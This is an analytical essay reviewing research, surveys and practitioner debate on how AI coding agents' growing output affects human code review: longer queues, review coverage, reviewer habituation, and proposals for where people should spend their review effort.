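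A few enormous changes can also raise an average. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request nearly doubled in size but still had only 61 lines, while 14% of pull requests had 500 lines or more. Much of the added review load there came from many more changes of ordinary size, though a minority were far larger than any in the planted-defect experiments.

The AI laboratories report even faster growth but give less detail. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Infobae, 2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work. At that rate of growth, a developer at the online shop who wrote 50 lines a day in 2024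 would now contribute 2,250. Reading one developer's daily code at 400 lines an hour would take more than five and a half hours. The disclosure does not show how much of the code anyone reads.

AI also writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). This figure doesn't measure the share of changes that people review. A developer may redirect an agent twice and then accept its 800 lines unread, and a colleague may read every line of a change that an agent made unaided.

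Companies that sell tools for engineering teams publish many similar figures, usually with little information about how they chose the teams. DX, one of them, found that the median pull request in its data grew by 64%. That is close to the growth at He and colleagues' company, whereas size stayed flat in Chen and Stratton's sample. NetForemost repeats a finding by another vendor, Faros, that 31% more pull requests merged without human review where teams used AI heavily. If that figure is a count rather than a share, it could simply reflect more pull requests overall. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) gives a clearer measure from one company, Assembled, where the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after engineers adopted agents. Assembled built an automated approver in response.

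### More code, worse drafts or stricter approval

The main disagreement about these results is over why review became slower. Reviewers may have more to read, the code may be worse, or firms may have tightened their rules for approving it.

The higher volume of changes can easily explain the longer waits. In the simple queue described earlier, if a reviewer who was busy 60% of the time received 35.7% more changes, they would be busy 81% of the time and the average wait would almost triple. Woodruff reports a much smaller increase of 59.9%, as one would expect if firms added reviewing time. At Jellyfish, engineers who used an AI reviewer shipped about twice as many pull requests. These were smaller and drew 39% fewer requests for changes, but took a median of 17.8 hours to finish, compared with 5.5 hours for everyone else's. Jellyfish attributes the delay to competition for reviewers' attention.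 The engineers chose whether to use the tool, so they may have differed in other ways, but poor drafts are unlikely to explain the longer times.

Higher volume may not explain the whole slowdown in Chen and Stratton's firms. They estimate that reviewing labour grew by 43.4%, slightly more than the number of pull requests, so the average reviewer would have been no busier if each pull request had needed the same work as before. Some projects may still have been short of reviewers, however, because extra reviewing time only helps if it comes from people who know the code and are allowed to approve it. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer interviewed for the study whose project had only one approver, who could look at the engineer's work about once a week.

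Worse drafts would explain the extra revisions reviewers asked for, the extra comments and some of the extra time, which is why Chen and Stratton include draft quality in their model. A higher volume of pull requests doesn't explain the extra revisions, because hurried reviewers should send back fewer drafts, as the growth in silent approvals suggests. Longer changes don't explain them either if the typical pull request stayed about the same size.

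The evidence for worse drafts is nevertheless indirect, because a request for revision depends on the reviewer as well as the code. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, participants looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written, although humans had written all of them. Such distrust could lead reviewers to comment and request revisions more often even if quality had not fallen. In the study by He and colleagues, AI-labelled pull requests went through no more rounds of review than others, and the researchers take this as a sign that the delay did not come from rework. But reviewers who approve half of all pull requests without comment send little back, so the lack of extra rounds is weak evidence of how good the drafts were.

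Stricter approval would also lengthen reviews and increase requests for changes. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said that the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after tracing outages to such code. If many firms did the same soon after adopting agents, a difference-in-differences estimate of the agents' effect would include the effect of the rule. A single interview is weak evidence of a pattern across hundreds of firms. And if a firm tightened its rules because faulty drafts caused outages, both the drafts and the rules help explain the longer reviews and additional requests for changes.

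At He and colleagues' company, pull requests by the same author in the same month mostly faced the same queue and general rules, yet the AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer after the first human review, with size held constant. General congestion and company-wide rule changes therefore cannot explain all of the delay, and the company's approval rules were becoming looser at the time. Something about the AI-labelled changes slowed their review, whether lower quality, harder tasks, reviewers' distrust, or authors who could not readily answer questions about code they had not written.

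Changes probably wait longer for review mainly because there are more of them, and the most likely reason they go through more revisions is that first drafts are worse. Tightened rules are the explanation with the weakest support on present evidence. A firm could test whether drafts have become worse by removing authors' names and AI labels from a random sample of old and new first drafts and asking reviewers to grade them all to one standard. The result would affect what the firm should do next, because extra reviewers shorten a queue but do not stop developers from submitting drafts that need three readings instead of one.

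## Public repositories: how agent-authored pull requests are reviewed

Outsiders cannot recheck most company figures, because the pull requests behind them are private. On GitHub, anyone can read an open-source project's pull requests, including every comment and approval and when it was made. Researchers have collected very large numbers of agents' pull requests from GitHub, but they disagree about how well people review them, often despite using the same data.

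### Data sets and the marks agents leave

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset behind much of this research. The dataset contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) produced in 116,211 repositories up to August 2025. It includes comments and reviews for 33,596 of these pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity).

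Another collection, Agents in the Wild, covers pull requests opened between May and November 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used it to find repositories with pull requests from both agents and people. The researchers sampled 3,000 of these repositories and downloaded the full history, up to February 2026, of the 2,860 they could still find. This was groundwork for a causal theory of code review, which they then built from practitioners' writing.

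Researchers in these studies did not watch the code being written, so they infer that an agent wrote a change from marks such as a bot account, a branch name beginning with "codex/", or the line "Generated with Claude Code". *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, but Claude Code and Codex, and usually Cursor, use the developer's account, so only a branch name or a signature identifies them.

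Such traces detect AI-written code less reliably than *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) argues. Bodkin and colleagues checked samples of pull requests identified as agent-written only by their branch names. They found positive evidence of an agent for 98% of the "copilot/" branches and 95% of the "codex/" branches, but for only 49% of "cursor/" and 42% of "claude/". The rest could have come from an agent or a person, because a person can choose the same branch name.

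A bigger problem is that some agent work leaves no mark. Codex's command-line version does not sign its changes by default, and neither do editors when a user accepts a code suggestion. Some projects also squash a branch's commits into one when they merge, which can erase the signatures.

The "human" pull requests in these comparisons therefore include some that agents wrote. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, removed 1,044 pull requests that bots or agents had created from AIDev's human sample, which left 5,574. The recognizable cases alone made up about 16% of the sample. Mixing the groups like this generally makes them look more alike than they are, so a study that finds no difference between agents and people is less convincing than one that finds a difference.

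### Size, speed and comments by agent

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-authored pull requests with the same number by people, all from popular Python repositories. It reports each difference as Cliff's delta, which for lines changed is the probability that a random agent-authored pull request changes more lines than a random human one, minus the probability that it changes fewer. Devin's delta of 0.27 means that, ignoring ties, its pull request would change more lines than the human one in about 64 of 100 pairs.

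| Agent | Lines changed | Time to merge | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +0.29 | −0.02* | +0.05* |
| Devin | +0.27 | −0.09 | +0.37 |
| Cursor | −0.04* | −0.07* | +0.24 |
| Codex | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Copilot | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.28 |

Chance could explain the values marked with an asterisk, as well as the difference in lines changed for all five agents together (−0.02). A study can therefore find that agents submit larger changes than people, smaller ones, or neither, depending on which agents it includes.

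Agents are usually unevenly represented, and in these repositories Codex wrote 6,057 of the 9,428 agent-authored pull requests. Projects merged 90% of Codex's finished pull requests and 38% of Devin's. This gap does not show that Codex's code was that much better, because a developer who opens Codex's pull request personally may have already discarded several bad attempts, while Devin's failures are more likely to be visible.

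The results for comments also conflict. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted an average of 2.24 comments on agent-authored pull requests and 1.54 on human ones. In Agarwal and colleagues' larger sample, 50.2% of agent-authored pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated.

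These results are compatible if most agent-authored pull requests pass with little discussion and a few need a great deal. The Python data fit this pattern, because the median was one comment for both groups and a few very long discussions seem to have raised the agents' average. Zhong and colleagues studied only conversations that took place, so their figure excludes pull requests that nobody discussed.

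Agent-authored pull requests merge faster than people's, but the relative gap is shrinking. In May 2025 the median time to merge in Agarwal and colleagues' sample was about 20 minutes for agents' pull requests and 5 hours for people's. By early 2026 it was 2 to 3 hours for agents' and about 8 hours for people's. Time to merge is measured from when the pull request opens, so a 20-minute merge may follow a careful review that GitHub has no record of. For example, a developer at the online shop might spend an hour with Claude Code, read the whole diff in the editor, and then open and merge the pull request within a minute.

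### Who comments, and to whom

Duma and colleagues report that 61% of the agent-authored pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories received no review. In repositories that also had pull requests in the human sample, the figure was 29%, lower than the 35% for human pull requests. The high overall figure therefore depends heavily on repositories with no pull requests in the human sample. Some of these may be projects where one developer directs an agent and merges the results, and where nobody reviewed much even before agents were used.

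In the shared repositories, at least one person commented on 30.1% of agent-authored pull requests and 30.8% of human-authored ones, based on combining categories that Duma and colleagues report. Another 41% of agent-authored pull requests and 35% of human-authored ones were reviewed only by AI.

These figures probably count only general discussion comments as review. Duma and colleagues analysed 39,122 comments on agent-authored pull requests, which is exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. AIDev stores formal approvals and comments on particular lines in separate tables. A pull request that somebody read and approved without commenting may therefore count as unreviewed, in which case the 61% figure is too high.

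Human comments on agent-authored and human-authored pull requests differed more in content than in frequency. In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agent-authored pull requests were commands to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% on human-authored ones. Excluding these commands and messages to other automated tools, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent-authored pull request and 0.74 per human-authored one. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm".

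Duma and colleagues treat commands as steering rather than evaluation, but the two can overlap. Their program looks for an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix", so it would classify "@copilot fix the rounding in the discount total" as steering, even though somebody had to find the rounding error before writing the command.

### Approval rises with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether individual reviewers become less careful as they get used to agents. It covers the 400 people in AIDev's records for January to July 2025 who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests. They submitted 11,429 reviews, about two thirds of all human reviews in the data.

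Between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews, the share that were approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The 14.5-point figure is the difference between the two ends of the trend. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so a tenth of that is one or two reviews. Just over half of the reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest did not change.

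The approval rate is the share of reviews that approve a change, so it can rise even if no more pull requests are accepted. Most reviews in the data only comment, without approving the change or requesting revisions. If a reviewer comments on three versions of a pull request and approves the fourth, the approval rate is 25%. If the next pull request needs only one round of comments before approval, its rate is 50%, but the reviewer has still approved one pull request each time. In the Python repositories that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, the probability that a project merged an agent's pull request stayed fairly stable as the project gained experience with agents.

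Yu and colleagues tested some other explanations for the trend. The typical agent-authored pull request did not get smaller, so the trend is unlikely to be due to easier reading. Reviewers are also unlikely to have become more lenient in general, because approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The human comparison probably includes mislabelled pull requests, because its total of 6,618 equals the 5,574 that Duma and colleagues kept plus the 1,044 they removed. Including the mislabelled pull requests would tend to hide a difference between agents and people rather than create one.

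The effect of a reviewer's experience is harder to separate from the effect of the date. Yu and colleagues fitted a model for each reviewer and found that approval was related to the number of earlier reviews but hardly at all to the date. However, a reviewer's number of earlier reviews increases over time, and 17 reviews provide little information for separating the two effects.

The statistical tests also treat the 400 reviewers as independent, even though people in the same project follow the same rules and often see the same agent's work. This assumption can matter a lot in AIDev. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed how soon developers modify merged code. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for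 lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 did. The rise in approval may well survive such a correction, but the very small p-values in the habituation study probably overstate its certainty.

### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over the less worrying explanation that reviewers learned which of the agents' work deserved approval. They would expect reviewers with justified trust to approve more while inspecting just as closely, but comments fell, which they take as a sign of less inspection. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments, with a correlation of −0.56.

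This argument is weak because comments mostly show what a reviewer found worth mentioning. If agents improved, or developers learned to give them better instructions, an equally careful reviewer would comment less and approve more, which would produce the same correlation. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality over time.

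The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes waited longer in the queue and then received less active reading, which fits the capacity argument. However, the records combine waiting and reading in one figure, so reading time could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The breakdown by agent is also ambiguous. The rise was clear for Copilot (9.1 points), but chance could explain the changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor. Among people who reviewed pull requests from several agents, the rates for Copilot, Codex and Devin each rose by about 9 points. This suggests that the reviewers changed rather than that one agent improved, but it is based on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and several agents may have improved at once.

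In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined 10,104 inline comments from the same reviews. The comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, although one might expect them to become shorter and vaguer if reviewers were losing interest. They also named files and functions and asked for action about as often, and their vocabulary was as varied. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technically specific the comments were, so a project could not rely on vaguer language as an early warning.

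A reviewer who approves a pull request without reading it leaves no comment to analyse. The remaining comments come disproportionately from careful reviews, so their quality could stay the same while the number of careless reviews grew. Stable comment quality therefore doesn't establish that reviewers' trust is justified, although it appears to favour that explanation.

The follow-up also found that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than two random groups of the same comments would, but people's comments did not change in a common direction. The differences may simply reflect changes in the code under review, since someone who reviews payment code in February and search code in June will use different words.

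The two explanations make different predictions about faulty changes. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes an agent submits are faulty. A new reviewer approves 28 of the 100, including 2 faulty ones. After six months, the reviewer approves 42. If the 14 additional approvals all go to sound changes, the reviewer has learned something useful. If 3 of them go to faulty changes, the reviewer is making the additional approvals with little regard to quality, because 3 in 14 is about the share of faulty changes overall. The approval rate is 42% in both cases. AIDev does not identify which changes are faulty, so it cannot be used to tell the two cases apart.

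Some evidence shows that projects review some types of change more often than others. Among the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' sample that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (changes to the structure of code that should not affect its behaviour) and 25% of bug fixes. For human pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. If people approved agents' work by reflex, the rates for agents would presumably vary less.

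This resembles the behaviour in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, where a busy reviewer skips whatever seems unlikely to contain an error. But skipping the review of tests is questionable, because later reviewers may take a passing test as reassurance even if it only confirms that the code matches the agent's misunderstanding.

The rise in approval is fairly well established for this group of reviewers, but its cause is unclear. Both explanations could be partly right, since a reviewer can learn that Copilot's documentation changes are usually fine and then become careless about its other work. To investigate the cause, a maintainer could compare the number of faults later found per approved agent change between reviewers' first months with an agent and their later months.

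### Fewer merges without human review

Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agent-authored pull requests became more common over time, which appears to contradict habituation. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-authored pull requests in their sample had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-authored pull requests. The share of repositories that merged all of their agents' pull requests without review fell from 34% to 13%.

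A minority of projects always accounted for most merges without review. In the median project, the rate was close to zero every month for both agents' and people's pull requests. The improvement therefore comes mostly from projects that had been merging agents' work without review and then began to review it.

Both trends can be real because they concern different things. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether pull requests were reviewed, while Yu and colleagues studied what happened during review, which excludes pull requests that nobody reviewed. The periods also barely overlap, since AIDev's reviews end in July 2025 and most of the improvement in coverage came later. The habituation study follows people who were already reviewing agents' work regularly, while the rise in coverage probably also includes people who had just started.

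A project can catch more defects when people review more of its changes, even if each review is less thorough. Suppose 100 merged changes each began with one defect. If people review 50 of the changes and catch 40% of the defects in them, they catch 20. If they later review 88 changes, they still catch at least 20 as long as they detect about 23% or more of the defects. Nobody has measured either detection rate in these repositories.

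This assumes that someone examines the code in each additional review. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, a pull request can count as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion is the developer who asked the agent for the change.

### Whether the prompter counts as a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the discussion. They calculated each group's share of the pull requests in each project, then averaged across projects, so small projects count as much as large ones. Their figures cover the whole period, including the early months when much of the agents' work went unreviewed.

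| Human participants | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or, for an agent, the person who invoked it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agents' pull requests get either about half as much independent review as people's or over a third more, depending on whether the agent is counted as a tool or as the author. If the agent is a tool, the developer who invoked it is the author and cannot review the change independently. Only the last two rows then count as independent review, which gives 25.4% for agents' pull requests and 48.0% for people's. If the agent is the author, the review by the developer who invoked it also counts as independent. This raises the agents' figure to 65.5% and leaves the human figure unchanged.

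A comparison of agent-authored and human pull requests within each of 1,553 projects also found a difference. The gap between 40.1% and 21.5% is therefore not just the result of developers using agents in solo projects.

The results also depend on which pull requests are counted and how they are grouped. On average, only about a quarter of a project's agent-authored pull requests involved anyone besides the person who invoked the agent. But when Agarwal and colleagues excluded unreviewed pull requests and looked at each project month by month, they found that in about half of the months, no pull request was reviewed by that person alone. Projects that review agents' work often involve someone else, but many projects don't review it or leave the review to the person who invoked the agent.

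Bot accounts also make independent review of Copilot's and Devin's work hard to measure, even with a fixed definition of "independent". When Copilot opens a pull request, the formal author is a bot, so the person who prompted it may be counted as a separate reviewer. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* tries to identify the prompter from the people assigned to the pull request or asked to review it. When the study used a narrower rule that excluded people who had only been asked to review, 29% of the comments attributed to prompters no longer counted as theirs.

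Which definition is better depends on what the review is for. The prompter can reasonably be counted as a partial reviewer for implementation defects, such as an empty basket that the agent did not handle. The 25.4% figure is more relevant for mistakes in the task, which may be the prompter's own, and for shared knowledge and accountability.

### AI research repositories and high-volume accounts

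Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 open-source repositories of organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before any of the agents' marks appeared, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of submitted pull requests carried a trace of AI. This figure is a minimum, for the reasons given above. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

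The study counted a merged pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its formal author submitted a review within eight weeks. Developers' comments on changes that their agent submitted through their own account therefore don't count as reviews. The study separated 42 "fleet" accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. The figures below are derived from the study's monthly totals.

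| Accounts and period | With human review | Lines per reviewed pull request | Human inline comments per reviewed pull request | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, early 2024 | 77% | 366 | 1.45 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary, no AI trace, June 2026 | 79% | 603 | 1.10 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary, AI trace, June 2026 | 71% | 772 | 1.11 | 1.4 |
| Fleet, early 2024 | 49% | 228 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| Fleet, June 2026 | 20% | 732 | 0.59 | 0.8 |

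Bodkin and colleagues emphasize the last column, where comments per thousand lines fell by more than half for ordinary accounts. They think this suggests that reviewers paid less attention. But much of the fall comes from the larger changes, as with the defect density at Cisco. If pull requests without an AI trace had stayed at 366 lines, their 1.10 comments each would be 3.0 per thousand lines, not 1.8. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request they reviewed, while the average pull request grew by 65%. Generated files and a few enormous changes may account for part of that growth, so it may overstate how much more reviewers had to read.

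Pull requests from ordinary accounts received almost exactly as many review comments whether or not they showed traces of AI. Either reviewers treated both kinds alike, or agents also wrote much of the code that appeared to be human. AI-marked changes had a lower review rate, but the difference disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. A few repositories that merge many AI-marked changes without review therefore probably account for most of the difference.

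The fleet accounts changed much more. Their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, when 40 active accounts merged 21,992 pull requests, an average of more than eight per account per working day. In June 2026 people reviewed only a fifth of the fleet accounts' pull requests, so these accounts made 15% of all merges but 39% of the merges without human review.

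Some of these accounts may not be running coding agents. Bodkin and colleagues defined the accounts by volume alone and did not classify their submissions, which could include routine updates that nobody would have reviewed before. About half of such pull requests already went unreviewed in early 2024. Some of the later decline comes from a change in which repositories were active, because in repositories active throughout, the typical quarterly review rate was 40%.

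Even so, the fleet accounts explain most of the overall drop in coverage. Across all accounts, the share of merged pull requests with human review fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the fleet accounts, it was 77% in both periods. Unlike developers at the customer-support software company described earlier, ordinary contributors to these open-source projects have so far had their work reviewed about as often as before, even though their changes are considerably longer.

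## What practitioners report and where they disagree

An approval on GitHub does not show how well the reviewer understood the change, so several organizations have surveyed developers. In November 2026, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Two thirds said pull requests had grown, 38% said review had slowed since they adopted AI, and 25% said it had sped up.

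In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them work where developers manually review most or all AI-generated code, yet do not follow every detail themselves, which suggests that a good deal of manual review involves only partial reading.

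Nearly half (47%) said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This is compatible with the 82%, because a change can get both kinds of review. 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, although checking the flagged problems does not reveal the ones the AI missed. Only 22% said their organizations track escaped defects, so most respondents had no company figures they could use to check whether review was catching less than before.

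### What the surveys can establish

Surveys by other vendors also find a bottleneck after the code is written, but each tends to find it near the sponsor's own product. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed over 1,100 developers and reported a "verification bottleneck". A survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes for Undo, which sells software for tracing the causes of failures, identified the main bottleneck as debugging, understanding and maintaining code, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Atlassian, which makes the task-tracking system Jira, surveyed more than 1,000 software professionals for *The Agentic Pivot* (2026), which lists planning, testing, review, and shipping and monitoring as bottlenecks.

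This can happen even if the sponsors distort nothing, because they choose the questions and the possible answers, and they probably reach many people who already care about the problem their product addresses. The surveys agree that writing code is no longer the main constraint, but they are weak evidence of which later step matters most.

Wording also affects what the answers mean. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes a survey of 163 software professionals in Finland. The researchers asked how people "validate" AI-generated code because respondents in a pilot had understood that word more easily than "evaluate". One developer may validate the code that calculates an online shop's discounts by reading it, while another may put a few items in a basket and check the price.

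Surveys of reviewers cannot measure a detection rate, however many people answer, because developers cannot report defects they failed to notice. Developers can report how long they wait for a review and how confident they feel, but they may misjudge their own reading. For example, most participants in the file-order experiment thought a file's position had not affected what they found.

### A theory built from 3,100 documents

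Agarwal and colleagues used practitioners' public writing to develop a theory of how more code might lead to worse review. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. It analysed each passage from three standpoints: one neutral, one looking for ways AI might weaken review, and one looking for ways AI might strengthen it. The researchers assembled the theory by hand because an automated attempt produced 15,029 shallow and overlapping causal statements.

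The theory has 26 constructs (factors such as review load or code quality) and 67 relationships between them. Most relationships are claims that more of one factor raises or lowers another. The theory separates three things that people often call "thoroughness". Review depth is the attention a reviewer gives a change, efficiency is how quickly the review gets done, and effectiveness is how well it finds problems. For example, a ten-minute approval could come from an efficient expert or from someone who skimmed.

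Several relationships form a feedback loop. At the online shop, it might work like this:

1. Agents submit more changes than the reviewers can read closely. A reviewer skims a change to the order in which the shop applies discounts, and approves it.
2. The reviewer never learns why a loyalty discount has to come before a voucher. Agarwal and colleagues call such gaps "comprehension debt". The agent's reasons were probably never written down, so no author can supply them later. The reviewer also gets less practice at finding subtle errors.
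3. A month later, an agent reverses the order while tidying the code. The reviewer does not know that the order matters and approves this change too, or spends an hour working it out.
4. If the reviewer takes the hour, there is less time for everything else in the queue. The reviewer skims more of it, and the loop begins again.

Parts of this account fit the growth in silent approvals at the customer-support software company and the more useful comments from Microsoft reviewers who already knew the file. Gergely Orosz writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for engineers, that he often hears of some reviewers approving whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments, while colleagues who still review carefully feel overloaded. These reports are anecdotal, but if they are typical, the people most able to stop the loop have the least time. The second step has the weakest support, because none of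 these studies measured how much reviewers understood a month after skimming a change.

In the theory, the loop can also run the other way, with distrust of AI-generated code making reviewers read more deeply and deeper reading improving their skill. One practitioner described reading such code line by line "like it's a puzzle". But sceptical reviewers are slower, so the review queue grows unless somebody gives them more time. Polished code also tends to make reviewers less sceptical because it looks as if a careful person wrote it.

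Practitioners disagree about whether fully automated review improves or harms code quality and security. Supporters say it catches real defects, including some that span several files. Critics say it catches style problems but misses faults that appear only under heavy load. Practitioners also disagree about how review policy affects waiting time. Requiring a person to approve every change lengthens the queue, while reserving human review for risky changes may shorten it.

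Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a set of claims to test. They studied documents written by vendors, early enthusiasts and possibly language models, among others. One document in the sample credits CodeRabbit with catching about 82% of planted bugs. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites a benchmark in which CodeRabbit caught 44% and a competitor, Greptile, around 82%. The two CodeRabbit figures may come from different tests, or someone may have attributed the 82% to the wrong product. A theory built from such documents can suggest what to measure, but the number of people who repeat a claim is little evidence that it is true.

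### Osmani on review as the scarce skill

Addy Osmani, an engineer who now works at Anthropic, makes the strongest claim for review, calling it "the most leveraged skill in software right now" in June 2026. Osmani argues that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, but an agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. A team can therefore ship only as fast as someone it trusts can become confident that the changes are right.

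AI reviewers can catch many bugs, but Osmani thinks people must still decide whether a change was worth making and notice requirements that nobody wrote down. He also thinks a person must be answerable when the change fails, because a team cannot hold a model responsible.

Osmani's argument for human judgment does not extend to reading every line, a practice he says "is over." He thinks how closely to read should depend on how much damage a failure could do, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. His example at one extreme is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start and runs an automated check before merging. Osmani considers this reasonable for Chen but dangerous for a team with many users.

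For everyone else, Osmani recommends refusing to review a change unless it comes with a statement of its purpose, the test output and proof that somebody ran it. The submitter, rather than the reviewer, then has to reconstruct the intent. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of forum discussions, reports that other developers already make similar demands. One team says it will not review pull requests of 500 lines or more, and some developers require authors to review their own changes first. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* likewise concludes that reviewers need visible evidence that a person understands the change and takes responsibility for it.

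One of Osmani's main statistics, that AI gives teams "four times the code for something like a tenth more delivered value", combines two figures with different baselines. Both come from GitClear, which sells tools for measuring code. The fourfold figure compares daily AI users with non-users, while the other, about 12%, compares the AI users with themselves a year earlier. If both measured the same kind of output, and the daily users had already produced 3.6 times as much as non-users the year before, a 12% increase would account for the fourfold gap. The figures therefore do not show that three quarters of the new code is of little value.

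### Laycock and Houck on where teams should learn

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks teams expect too much of code review. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) asks why teams wait until the code is finished to share knowledge, teach junior engineers and discuss the design. Laycock would have them compare possible designs before implementing one, learn through pair programming, and use automated tests to enforce the important design rules. People would then review only exceptions, such as changes that cross a security boundary or that the team is not confident about. Laycock also objects to handing all review to an AI, because that would be "automating the ceremony" without asking what it was for.

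The best argument for this approach is that the time a design discussion takes depends on the number of decisions, while the time a review takes depends on the amount of code. An hour spent agreeing how the shop's discounts should combine is just as useful whether the agent writes 200 lines or 2,000. The discussion also addresses mistakes in the task itself, which are hard for the person who wrote the prompt to notice when reviewing the result. In a 2026 survey by the venture capital firm Madrona, *On to the Next Bottleneck*, 57% of respondents named the review queue as a bottleneck and 49% named unclear specifications or requirements, so poor instructions seem to be a common problem too.

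However, agreeing on a design early does not catch errors in implementing it. In the file-order experiment, the documentation correctly included a discount for level 2 customers, but the code omitted it. A design meeting would not have prevented that error, although a test might have caught it. Laycock gives no data on how many defects teams miss when they work this way.

Brian Houck of DX, whose conference panel debate with Laycock prompted both of their essays, wants to keep human review but change what reviewers spend their time on. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) argues that teams could reasonably aim to automate all of review if it existed only to find defects. Because review also spreads knowledge and builds shared ownership, Houck thinks a team should work out which of these benefits it would lose before it drops the human reader. Houck says AI should reduce the time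 spent on review but not how much people learn from it. AI would handle routine checks and flag risky changes, and people would make the decisions.

Houck also blames part of the overload on bad habits that predate AI. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted for review. Smaller changes and better descriptions would make each review easier, but they may not be enough. Osmani cites data from the vendor Faros in which teams with mature engineering practices suffered as much from the extra volume as other teams. Asking people to review for longer may not work either. Houck's earlier research found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing, or 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week, which is about what Google's developers already spent before coding agents arrived.

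Laycock and Houck both worry that software will grow while the people responsible for it understand less and less of it. They disagree about whether compulsory review prevents this. Laycock doubts it, and wants engineers "to understand systems, not diffs". The LeadDev survey gives that doubt some support, since most respondents did not follow every detail of the AI-generated changes they reviewed. But some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample report the opposite danger, that people who attend only to design and intent never learn how the code behaves. Both could be right, in which case a team that replaced review with design meetings would still have a gap in its knowledge, but a different one. Comparing the two approaches would require asking developers on each kind of team to explain or repair parts of the system without AI help, and neither Laycock nor Houck cites such a test.

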